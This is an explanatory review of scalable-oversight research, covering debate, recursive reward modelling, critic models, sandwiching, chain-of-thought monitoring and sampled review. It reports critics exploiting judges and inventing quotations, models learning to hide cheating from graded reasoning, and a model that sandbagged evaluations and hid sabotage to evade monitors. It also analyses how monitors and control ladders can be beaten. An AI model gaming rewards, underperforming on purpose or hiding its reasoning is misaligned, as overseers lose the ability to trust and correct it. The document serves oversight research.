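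Bob's limits resemble what Elasky and colleagues found. He learned to tell right answers from wrong ones well when the researchers rewarded him directly for it, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge was too noisy or too resistant to changing its verdict, which would limit how much even a critic who knew the right answer could help.

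The judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning, which made this outcome supervision. If Bob exposes a faulty step, Alice's answer may still be right, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. In debate theory, a judge is supposed to save effort by checking one small step, but having to rule on the final answer removes much of that saving.

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in a similar way, also on mathematics with a weaker judge, but their results were less reassuring. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues note that the starting model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. That may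 explain part of the difference, although Kenton's team saw the same kind of exploitation in early runs. They now think that hacking the judge is the default result of debate training unless developers restrain the players.

*When Debate Fails* uses reinforcement learning to test prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed to handle obfuscated arguments. It reports misaligned incentives even though Guan and Hou had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

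### Giving the judge more to read

A longer debate gives both the honest and the dishonest side more room to influence the judge, whether by explaining or by distracting. Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with debates that stopped after the opening statements. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict in both formats 94% to 99% of the time, and the rebuttals made no measurable difference to its score. In the coding experiments, adding a second consultant didn't close the gap, since this added more advocacy but no independent check. Nearly all the benefit came from one critique by somebody other than the proposer.

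Kenton and colleagues found that a further turn helped in one case, when they weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Alice's rebuttal then kept the judge more reliable during training, and she was nearly as accurate as in a debate before the normal judge. The extra turn did not help the normal judge. In the debates where the rebuttal helped, Bob routinely invented quotations, and Alice responded with accusations and capital letters.

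Training failed when Bob's critiques had no word limit. They grew longer and longer, and Bob won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, and the runs had similar accuracy. People may also favour length, since longer arguments had the largest estimated effect in Liu and colleagues' experiment, at 11.1 points, although the interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3.

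Making solutions easier to check step by step didn't work either. In a run without Bob, Kenton and colleagues had Alice present her solution as short numbered steps so the judge could check each one. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary RLAIF and then fell faster. They suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. It also left Alice in control of the content of every step.

These results favour a short, independent critique over a long argument, provided the judge checks it. None of the experiments tested a low-bandwidth overseer. Carro's participants read up to 600 words of debate, and Kenton's judge read a full solution before reaching Bob's critique, while Christiano's safe limit allows an overseer two or three words. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that a critic may need more space than the word limits allow to explain a subtle error. In 150 words, Bob could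 easily quote the definition on page 143 and say that it changes the fee, but he would struggle to go through every other use of "fee" in the contract to show that the definition applies.

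## Recursive reward modelling and assisted judgement of results

In recursive reward modelling, developers train assistants to help the overseer judge results, whereas the two systems in a debate each try to win. The overseer still judges only the finished result and returns a rating or a preference, so this is outcome supervision with little feedback. The assistants affect bandwidth in Saunders's sense, which is how much the overseer takes in per judgement. With their help, she might judge a 200-page task after reading a few pages.

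### A ladder of reward models

Leike and colleagues build on ordinary reward modelling, in which an agent is trained with rewards from a model of people's judgements. They recommend that the user keep giving feedback during training, because agents learn to exploit a reward model that no longer changes. In one Atari game, an agent trained with a frozen reward model earned higher and higher rewards from that model while its actual game score collapsed.

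This stops working when the user can't tell a good result from a bad one. Leike and colleagues give the examples of machine code, a company's computer network, and a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem appear only later. Their solution is to repeat the procedure:

1. Train agent A₁ by reward modelling on a task that people can judge unaided.
2. Have A₁ help people judge a harder task, and train A₂ on their judgements.
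3. Have A₂ help people judge a harder task still, and so on.

At level k, the reward model learns to predict

H( x, Aₖ₋₁(x) ),

where x is the result, Aₖ₋₁(x) is what the assistant provides about it, and H is the verdict of a person who has both.

To train an agent to write a fantasy novel, for instance, developers would first train assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could do these jobs, even if they could not write a novel.

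Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from feedback, and that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Repeating the procedure also requires that the work of judging a task can be split into tasks simpler and narrower than the original. Otherwise people would need an assistant as capable as the agent they are trying to train.

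They concede that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can take as much work as finding it, and suggest asking for an explanation as well. Similarly, in the contract question, an overseer needs a report with quotations and sums, because the figure "$2 million" alone gives them nothing to check.

Evidence is mixed on whether judging a result is easier than producing one. Judging was easier for all of Elasky's models, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite a finding by Sinha and colleagues that language models often fail to show what is wrong with a subtly incorrect program, even when they can write a correct one from scratch.

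The list of checks also has to be complete. If no one assesses some aspect of the result, the new agent may change that aspect in whatever way raises its score. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for omissions.

### Verdicts in place of demonstrations

In the comments on *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), the forum post that announced the paper, Wei Dai asked whether the proposal was just part of Christiano's research programme. Leike wasn't sure, and said his team had taken amplification to mean imitating an expert's reasoning. Christiano replied that iterated amplification covers any method that combines a procedure for making an agent more capable, usually by splitting up a task among copies of it, with a training step that turns the slow, strong combination into a fast agent. Recursive reward modelling has both,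 since the person with an assistant is the strong combination and reward modelling is the training step. Christiano believed DeepMind had arrived at the idea mostly independently.

The two versions differ in what the person supplies. In one, an expert demonstrates reasoning. To work out how many pineapples there are in Denmark, the expert might ask about the population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples are stored, and the model learns to break down questions in the same way. In recursive reward modelling, Leike explained in the comments, people split up only the evaluation, and nobody shows the agent how to work. His smallest example is close to a debate that ends after one reply: one agent proposes a plan, another names its biggest weakness, and a person decides whether it really is a weakness and how much it matters.

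An agent trained on human judgements of its results can discover methods that no expert would have demonstrated. Leike and colleagues expect imitation of expert reasoning to be easier to interpret and trust, but doubt that it will always be competitive. However, like the models already described that train on an overseer's approval, an agent trained on judgements of its results will look for whatever the person and her assistants overrate.

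Dai also objected that people's judgement is known to be reliable only in fairly familiar situations, and that a capable AI could take its user far outside them. Leike agreed that this was important but said it was beyond the scope of the paper. The method does not restrict what an assistant may write, so the person is as exposed to an attack as any high-bandwidth overseer.

### Three assistants for the contract

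Suppose an agent writes a three-page report that puts the cost of leaving the 200-page contract at $2 million and quotes the clause on page 43. A lawyer has 15 minutes to rate the report, with three assistants to help her. One checks quotations, one redoes sums, and one looks for definitions of the words in any clause the report relies on.

The first two assistants find nothing wrong, because the quotation is accurate and the sum follows from it. The third points out that page 143 defines "fee". The lawyer opens that page, sees that the cost is really $5 million, and gives the report a low rating. She has read about five pages. After enough ratings like this, the reward model learns to mark down reports that overlook definitions, and the agent learns to look them up by whatever method works.

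Without the definitions assistant, the lawyer would have two favourable notes on a wrong report, and she might trust it more than if she'd had no help. The same mistake gets through iterated amplification when nobody asks about the word "fee", and it gets through recursive reward modelling when nobody thought to train an assistant to check definitions. One such assistant can check every contract, so each overseer doesn't have to think of the question. But if no assistant checks the deadline for giving notice, for example, the agent loses no reward by getting it wrong.

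Suppose the agent trains on 1,000 contracts, 200 of which contain a definition that changes the answer, and at first it misses all 200. If the definitions assistant catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other contracts, it flags 180 wrong reports and 40 right ones. The lawyer can check each of the 220 flags in a few minutes. Only 20 wrong reports get past her, compared with 200 if she had no assistant and missed every definition herself.

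The definitions assistant needs training too. A person can check a definition it reports by looking at the page, but if it reports that there isn't one, she has to read the entire contract to be sure, so judging that answer is no easier than producing it. Developers can avoid this problem by inserting definitions into contracts, so that they know the correct answers in advance.

### Summaries of whole novels

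Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried something close to this method on a realistic task. They trained GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words, although the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary remained.

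Labellers wrote some summaries for the model to imitate. They also chose the better of two summaries, and a reward model learned from these choices and was used to train the summarising model. A labeller judging an upper-level summary read only the summaries the model had been given, not the underlying text. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting data from people who had read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per item.

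To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, scores that some human-written summaries also received. But on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like a list of events.

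The project also compared verdicts with demonstrations, using short passages and a smaller model. Training on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 demonstrations. With twice as much data, the mixture was clearly better. Labellers could also make a comparison in a third of the time it took to write a summary, which supports Leike's preference for verdicts.

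Splitting up the books caused certain kinds of mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A labeller who saw the same passage might not have noticed the mistake, and a labeller at the next level up would have seen only the model's account. Details can also seem trivial when they appear but matter much later, as in a detective story, and nothing at the lowest level shows that they should be kept.

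Wu and colleagues trained each summary as a separate task, with no reward passing between levels. As in MONA, the model therefore couldn't gain reward at a lower level by misleading the level above, but it also got no reward for preserving details that the level above would need.

The tree makes mistakes easier to trace, because anyone who doubts a statement in the final summary can often follow it down through the levels to the original passage.

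### Critics and sandwiching

Developers can train a critic to look for faults in general, rather than an assistant for each kind of mistake. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI did this for summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). People who read the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The results also suggested that even large models could detect flaws that their criticisms left out.

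In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a critic model partly on code in which contractors had planted bugs. The critic caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also reported some nonexistent bugs. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. In 2026, Elasky's and Kenton's teams tested critics with judges that were also models. The critics helped under some conditions, mainly when the critic knew more than the judge and the judge did its own checking.

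Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily lead to better verdicts. To measure how good verdicts are, researchers need a task that participants can't judge well alone but that has known answers. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for this in 2021, now called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then check those answers against the experts' answers.

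Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried this with two sets of hard questions: MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY, the questions about long stories used in many debate experiments. Participants could only chat with an unreliable model, yet they did better than either people or the model working alone. Bowman and colleagues presented this as a simple proof of concept.

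Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the result. On MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly. This would make sense if successful participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions and guesses among four options on the others, while the model gets 65% right both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. Alone, the person gets about 48 right and the model gets 65. If she accepts the model's answer whenever she doesn't know, they get about 76 right together, without her evaluating any of its answers. This advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question she can.

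### Judges who know the model's answer

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model chose the right one 75% of the time. The baseline was again open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it chose.

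In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after chatting with a model. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat. In the second, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They read the model's answer and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by the same model, that they could research to check its answer.

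| What participants had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First experiment: no help | 55% |
| First experiment: chat | 69% |
| First experiment: chat and arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Second experiment: model's answer and online research | 74% |
| Second experiment: the same, with suggested research questions | 73% |
| Second experiment: online research only (10 people) | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

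Neither kind of help produced a statistically significant improvement over open consultancy, and no group beat the model, which participants could have matched by always agreeing with it. In the first part of the second experiment, people with the suggested questions did slightly worse than those without. This difference disappeared after Recchia and colleagues changed the instructions and offered $15 for each correct answer.

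In the second experiment, participants became more confident in the model's answer after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains several true claims, and a participant who confirms a few of them may then trust the conclusion too. In the contract report, the quotation and the sum would both have passed such a check.

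More encouragingly, participants in the first experiment moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. In an exploratory analysis, those who had read arguments for both sides were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues looked at 72 conversations in which the participant was right and the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would be unlikely to work against a model that deceives competently.

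Scores varied most among the ten people who worked without AI. Two of them got 90% and 88% right, more than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. This could be due to who happened to be in such a small group, or the model's answers may have held back the most capable participants.

These findings are a particular problem for recursive reward modelling because the person must see the result she is judging. Even if developers hide it, she may guess what it is. For example, someone assessing whether an AI is aligned will expect it to claim that it is. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect. They mention earlier proposals to reduce confirmation bias by showing the system's answer later. In the contract example, the lawyer would get the assistants' notes before the report's figure.

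The protocols were simple, and experts judged only about 40% of the suggested research questions likely to be useful, so a better assistant might have helped. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy when the consultant was a modern frontier model. Their results also fit a review they cite of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that when an AI was better than people at a task, people working with it typically did worse than the AI alone.

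### How errors pass up the levels

An assistant's mistake can lead a person to give an inaccurate rating, which becomes training data for the next agent. That agent later assists with a harder task. Leike and colleagues consider it an open question whether errors grow or shrink from one agent to the next.

Suppose people at every level misjudge 2% of results through mistakes of their own, and that the level below contributes further errors in proportion to its own error rate:

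eₖ = 0.02 + g × eₖ₋₁.

If g is 0.5, the error rate never exceeds 4% at any number of levels. If g is 1, it reaches 20% after ten levels. If g is 1.5, it passes 60% at the seventh level. The lawyer keeps g low by reading page 143 herself instead of relying on what the assistant says about it. Reinforcement learning can push g above 1, because an agent that discovers a rare mistake in how it is rated will exploit that mistake as often as it can.

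Leike and colleagues hope to reduce errors by using several assistants at once or training some to look for the others' mistakes. If developers could prove a limit on accumulated errors, they could argue by induction that the whole series of agents is safe, since the first agent would be aligned and each aligned agent would help people train an aligned successor.

The book summaries are the best evidence here, and they suggest that errors accumulate. Whole-book summaries received lower ratings than any of the individual steps that produced them. Training on all levels of the tree worked no better than training on a small part near the bottom, and the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Part of the reason may be specific to summaries. Each level shortens the text by a factor of five to ten, so even if an important detail has a 90% chance of surviving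 each level, it has only a 66% chance of surviving four. An assistant that reports a page number doesn't lose information this way, because the person can still open the page.

### Four games against a stronger opponent

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, the study of chains of overseers mentioned earlier, Engels and colleagues assume that the stronger system at each level is trying to defeat oversight. If the overseer succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer at the next level. With skill ratings E in Elo points, the chance of success at one level is

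p = 1 / ( 1 + 10^((E_opponent − E_overseer)/400) ),

and the chance for the whole ladder is the product of the chances at every level.

Skill at overseeing can differ from general ability, so Engels and colleagues had models of varying general ability play four games against each other. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. The last column gives the estimated success rate when the final opponent is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability and the number of levels is chosen to make success most likely.

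| Game | What the overseer has to do | Who gains more from general ability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other three games, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, while random play in the others almost never succeeds. The 51.7% is therefore hardly evidence that debate can bridge a gap of this size.

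More levels help only if the game favours the overseer. If overseer and opponent are evenly matched at equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in the game, bridging a 400-point gap in one step succeeds 9% of the time. Each of two 200-point steps succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. If the overseer instead has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and four steps 52%. The rate falls after rising because the extra chances to fail eventually outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. This advantage is a numerical version of Leike's assumption that judging is easier than producing.

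Backdoor Code is the worrying case because stronger models gained more as attackers than as overseers. Their gain as attackers came mainly from writing hidden faults that worked. Working faults written by stronger attackers were no harder to spot than those written by weaker ones.

These estimates are rough because the researchers told the models to behave deceptively, and because the calculation treats the levels as independent, although an error at one could make an error at the next more likely. Recursive reward modelling might do better than this because a person takes part at every level and most of its agents may not be trying to defeat oversight.

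### Assistants with the same blind spots

Leike and colleagues say that all the agents in a ladder could be copies of one model. This would be convenient, but an assistant is useful only if it notices the agent's mistakes, and a copy of the agent may overlook them too.

Suppose the contract agent and the definitions assistant each miss 50 of 1,000 unusual definitions. If their misses are independent, both will miss about two or three of the same definitions, but if they have the same blind spots, both will miss all 50. The assistant finds 95% of the definitions in either case, so developers can't distinguish the two cases with an ordinary accuracy test. They would have to test the assistant on contracts where the agent has already made a mistake.

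Training can also increase the overlap. The agent loses reward for mistakes the assistant catches and gradually stops making them, but it loses none for mistakes the assistant misses. An assistant that caught most of the agent's errors at the start may catch few of those that remain.

In Recchia's second experiment, the same model wrote both the answers and the questions for checking them. Even when its answer was wrong, experts thought at least one of its questions would probably steer a non-expert towards the right answer, though that question was often mixed in with several less useful ones.

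Using a different model as the assistant is an obvious remedy, but it has its own risks. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that a model used as an overseer may fail because of hidden biases, or that a more powerful model may exploit it. Ordinary software shares fewer weaknesses with a language model. A program that lists every sentence containing "fee" and "means" can't be persuaded to skip one, although it would miss a definition worded differently.

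The same review raises the question of how a person should respond when a system trained with assisted oversight seems to be misbehaving. Suppose all three assistants approve the $2 million report, but the lawyer thinks the word "fee" looks odd. The assistants have read the whole contract and she hasn't, so she may be wrong. If she always defers to them, her own knowledge adds nothing, but she would lose the benefit of their reading if she always overruled them. She could settle the matter by reading the contract herself, but that takes nearly seven hours, so she can do it for only a few of the 1,000 reports.

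## How each regime tests the other and how they can be combined

Ought's volunteers read for minutes at a time, but Saunders thought that experiments of this kind could also guide work on low-bandwidth oversight. He used "bandwidth" to mean how much the overseer takes in per judgement. He claimed that if high-bandwidth oversight fails, low-bandwidth oversight will fail too, and that if the high-bandwidth version succeeds, designers might be able to split each of its subtasks into low-bandwidth ones.

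### What a failure with large pieces implies

The claim about failure holds for capability. A high-bandwidth overseer can do whatever a low-bandwidth one can, because she can follow the same manual, open only a few words and pass on the rest unread. If W_high and W_low are the ways of working open to each, W_low is contained in W_high, so

max ability over W_high ≥ max ability over W_low.

If the best way of working with large pieces isn't good enough, no way of working with small ones will be.

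This inequality compares the best possible arrangements, though, while an experiment tests only the arrangements people tried. The programmers in the relay experiment had no manual, whereas the designers of a low-bandwidth scheme would spend years writing one. The programmers' poor results are therefore only weak evidence against such a scheme.

For security, the inequality reverses. An attacker chooses the worst input available, so an overseer is only as secure as her behaviour on the worst thing she might read. If X_high and X_low are the inputs each overseer may see, then

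min good behaviour over X_high ≤ min good behaviour over X_low.

For manipulative text, a failure in the low-bandwidth regime is more informative about the other regime than a failure in the high-bandwidth regime. If testers find a three-word message that corrupts a low-bandwidth overseer, it will probably corrupt a high-bandwidth overseer too, unless the surrounding text puts her on her guard. But if a manipulative passage on page 183 of the contract corrupts a tree of high-bandwidth overseers, that is no evidence against a scheme in which nobody reads the whole passage, since designers restrict what overseers read precisely to remove such attacks.

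Whether Saunders's claim applies therefore depends on why the high-bandwidth scheme failed. In Ought's film-review experiment, most of the false claims got through because participants overlooked missing evidence. That was a failure of ability, and people who saw even less of the argument are unlikely to have done better.

### Splitting a fifteen-minute task again

Saunders was more cautious about success, saying only that it "might" carry over. In the contract example, one helper reads five pages in ten minutes and sends back the definition of "fee". At 500 words a page, those five pages make more than 800 pieces of three words each. With pieces that small, helpers can still find a phrase that defines "fee", but they may not be able to decide whether the context requires a different meaning.

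Success with large pieces therefore carries over to small ones only as far as people can spell out what they did in their fifteen minutes. Experimenters could test this by having successful participants write down every question they asked themselves, then giving those questions to people who see only fragments. Ought took a step in this direction with its 650-character limit, and its trees already became very large.

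### Problems that good judgement hides

Saunders also recommended thinking through the low-bandwidth version to find problems that still matter in the high-bandwidth version but may be less obvious there.

One such problem is the unsafe combination of subtasks, in which one copy describes the user's values and another optimises for the description. Designers of a low-bandwidth scheme have to write this split down, so a reviewer can object to it. In a high-bandwidth scheme, the overseer may make the same split without recording it. For example, she may ask one helper to summarise what the company wants and another to find the plan that best satisfies the summary. The second helper could point out that the summary may be wrong, but nobody has told him to, and a polished ten-page summary looks less like a guess than a placeholder would.

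Philosophical questions are similar. Saunders noted that an overseer's good sense is most likely to be enough if odd cases don't come up, so the designers may not discover that they had no theory of how to decide until an odd case arrives. They can also postpone defining "corrigible" as long as the people in the tree happen to agree about how to behave.

Designers of a high-bandwidth scheme could look for places where it depends on the judgement of whoever receives the task. They could draft its instructions as if for someone who sees only a few words, and note where they can't write the next one.

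### High-bandwidth oversight as a stopgap

Saunders saw a use for high-bandwidth oversight even if it never became secure. He thought developers could already build some version of it in 2018, and that it replaced unsolved philosophical problems with difficult machine-learning ones. In his view, it could serve as a medium-term measure or a fallback, for limited tasks and a limited time, while researchers prepared a method that scales.

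Such limits do reduce the risk. In the earlier example, cutting the number of copies used in a task from a million to a thousand lowers the chance of at least one serious lapse from 63% to 0.1%. Accepting documents only from trusted sources makes planted attacks less likely, and training the model for fewer rounds gives it less opportunity to learn what corrupts its overseer.

Knowing when to stop is difficult. Saunders said that developers would need ways to find out how far the approach could scale before it failed. A gradual decline in quality would give them some warning, but a corrupted copy may keep writing sensible answers. They couldn't tell from a year of good results how close the system was to failing, so they would have to set the limits beforehand.

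### Reading the reasoning but grading only the result

Developers can also combine different kinds of oversight in one system. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can grade the answer alone, which is outcome supervision, and still read the reasoning. The overseer then sees much more than the answer, but the model gets feedback only on the answer.

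The reason to withhold a grade is that a model can raise it by changing what it writes instead of what it does. Suppose honest attempts at a set of hard tasks score 0.6 on average, cheating scores 1.0, and a grader who finds cheating in the reasoning deducts 0.8.

| What the model does | Reward if only the result counts | Reward if the reasoning counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
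| Cheats and writes about it | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If developers grade the model's reasoning as well as its results, honest work earns more reward than open cheating, as they intended, but cheating without mentioning it in the reasoning earns more than either. Once the model tries this, training will reinforce it. If developers grade only the results, the model can still earn more reward by cheating, but it has no incentive to leave the cheating out of its reasoning.

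In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) strongly penalised a model during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and continued to cheat.

Reading an AI's reasoning without grading it is useful only if developers act on what they read. Suppose the people who wrote the contract AI's training answer key missed definitions in the contracts, and a lawyer finds this in the AI's reasoning: "Page 143 redefines the fee, but the expected answer is probably $2 million." If she marks the AI down for that sentence, it may learn to omit it. Correcting the key instead would remove the reward for giving the wrong answer.

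Even then, some pressure on the reasoning remains. If developers run the training eight times and keep the run with the cleanest reasoning, they apply log₂ 8 = 3 bits of selection. That is far less than the 22 bits in the earlier reinforcement learning example, but it grows if they keep discarding runs on this basis.

### Astra's reasoning became less informative

OpenAI has a policy of not penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, but in 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally broken this policy. Its announcement, reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, says that a limited amount of chain-of-thought grading affected released models. OpenAI fixed the faulty reward pathways and found no clear evidence of harm. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation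 outside OpenAI, explains that the graders were language models that scored transcripts for training, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought.

OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can predict an agent's behaviour, including misbehaviour such as deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gives a second reason for confidence in monitoring.

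GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, weakened both reasons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. The system card, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

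OpenAI notes that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

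The lower number of flags is reassuring only if the monitor was equally good at catching misbehavior in both models. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80 cases. Forty flags for Astra could mean that it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor caught the same share, or that it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught half as large a share. If the monitor relied on the chain of thought, a less informative one would reduce the number of flags even if Astra misbehaved just as often.

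If graders never saw Astra's reasoning, leaving the reasoning ungraded was not enough to keep it informative. Leaving it ungraded removes one incentive to hide things but doesn't require a model to write down everything it uses. Grading a model's results may also affect its reasoning indirectly, since the same network produces both.

A model's design may also affect how much of its reasoning humans can read. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which process text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work without writing it down. The safety experts Fortune quoted were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning was completely opaque. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on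 an industry standard for monitorability.

Developers have a few ways to recover some of the lost information, though none can recover a thought that the model never wrote down. In its earlier study, OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax". Asking the model follow-up questions and reading the reasoning behind its replies also helped. In the forum thread *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a commenter suggested having another model paraphrase each sentence of the reasoning as the first model writes it, which would disrupt any code hidden in the wording.

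*Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year the chain of thought will very probably be unable to do what developers now rely on it for. OpenAI still considers the chain of thought useful. Its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes measuring monitorability both during training and before deployment. OpenAI has also said that the Astra results show the need for ways to audit alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

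### Checking everything briefly and a sample closely

Another way to combine the regimes is to vary how much the overseer takes in. She checks every result briefly and reads a random sample in full. If a fraction p of tasks contain an error that only close reading reveals, the chance that n readings find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Tasks with a hidden error | Chance that 100 readings find one | Readings needed for a 95% chance |
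|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

At nearly seven hours per contract, one lawyer would need about six months for 149 readings and about ten years for nearly 3,000. The table also assumes that she always recognises the error. If she recognises it 60% of the time, the 87% falls to 70%.

If the overseer reads 100 tasks and finds no errors, the developers can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of all tasks contain a hidden error. Sampling is good at revealing recurrent faults, such as ignoring definitions in contracts, which the developers can then correct everywhere. It is poor protection against a single disastrous mistake, because an overseer who reads 100 tasks out of 10,000 has a 99% chance of missing it.

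Close reading also measures how well the brief checks work. If the lawyer spends a day on 100 reports that she had approved in two minutes each, any errors she finds are ones the brief check missed. She can then lengthen the check or add a question about definitions. The 100 reports have to be chosen at random, because errors in reports that already looked suspicious don't reliably indicate how many errors are in the rest.

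Developers can draw a second sample from tasks that look risky. Suppose 0.1% of tasks contain hidden errors, and an automated check flags a fifth of all tasks, which include 80% of those errors. A reviewer who reads 100 flagged tasks then has a 33% chance of finding at least one error, compared with 10% for 100 tasks chosen at random. But a model that learns what triggers the flag can avoid it, which is another reason to keep reading some tasks at random.

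Sampling can deter cheating during training, but the penalty has to be large. If cheating gains one point whenever nobody reads the task closely, and overseers closely read one task in 100, a discovered cheat must lose more than 99 points to make cheating unprofitable on average. Overseers will also rarely apply the penalty. If the model cheats on 2% of tasks, they will catch it about once in every 5,000 tasks.

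This use of sampling conflicts with leaving the reasoning ungraded. If a reader discovers cheating only because the reasoning mentions it, and then lowers the grade, the model again loses reward for what it wrote in its reasoning. To avoid this, developers could have one group of readers grade the sampled results without seeing the reasoning, and a second group read the reasoning and report only to the developers.

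### How much people can review

Sampling requires people with time to read closely. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of code changes roughly tripled. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment, so people mostly absorbed the extra work through quick approvals.

The total amount of close attention still increased, but far less than the volume of code. Although the share of changes with a written human comment roughly halved, their number rose by about two-thirds. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose to about nine times its earlier level.

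The company averaged about 7,000 changes a month over the whole study, so 149 random close readings would cover about 2% of them. That seems manageable for a company whose developers already comment on a fifth of all changes. However, reviewers choose where to comment, so their comments can't be used to reliably estimate the errors in the other changes. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review, and tracking the code that people no longer examine.

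Automated accounts get even less human attention. Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts in open-source AI projects that had 300 or more changes merged in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of such accounts' changes in early 2024, but less than 30% later. Part of the decline came from a shift in which projects were active, since the typical rate was 40% when the researchers followed the same projects throughout. Only 3% to 7% of the accounts' changes received a comment on a specific line.

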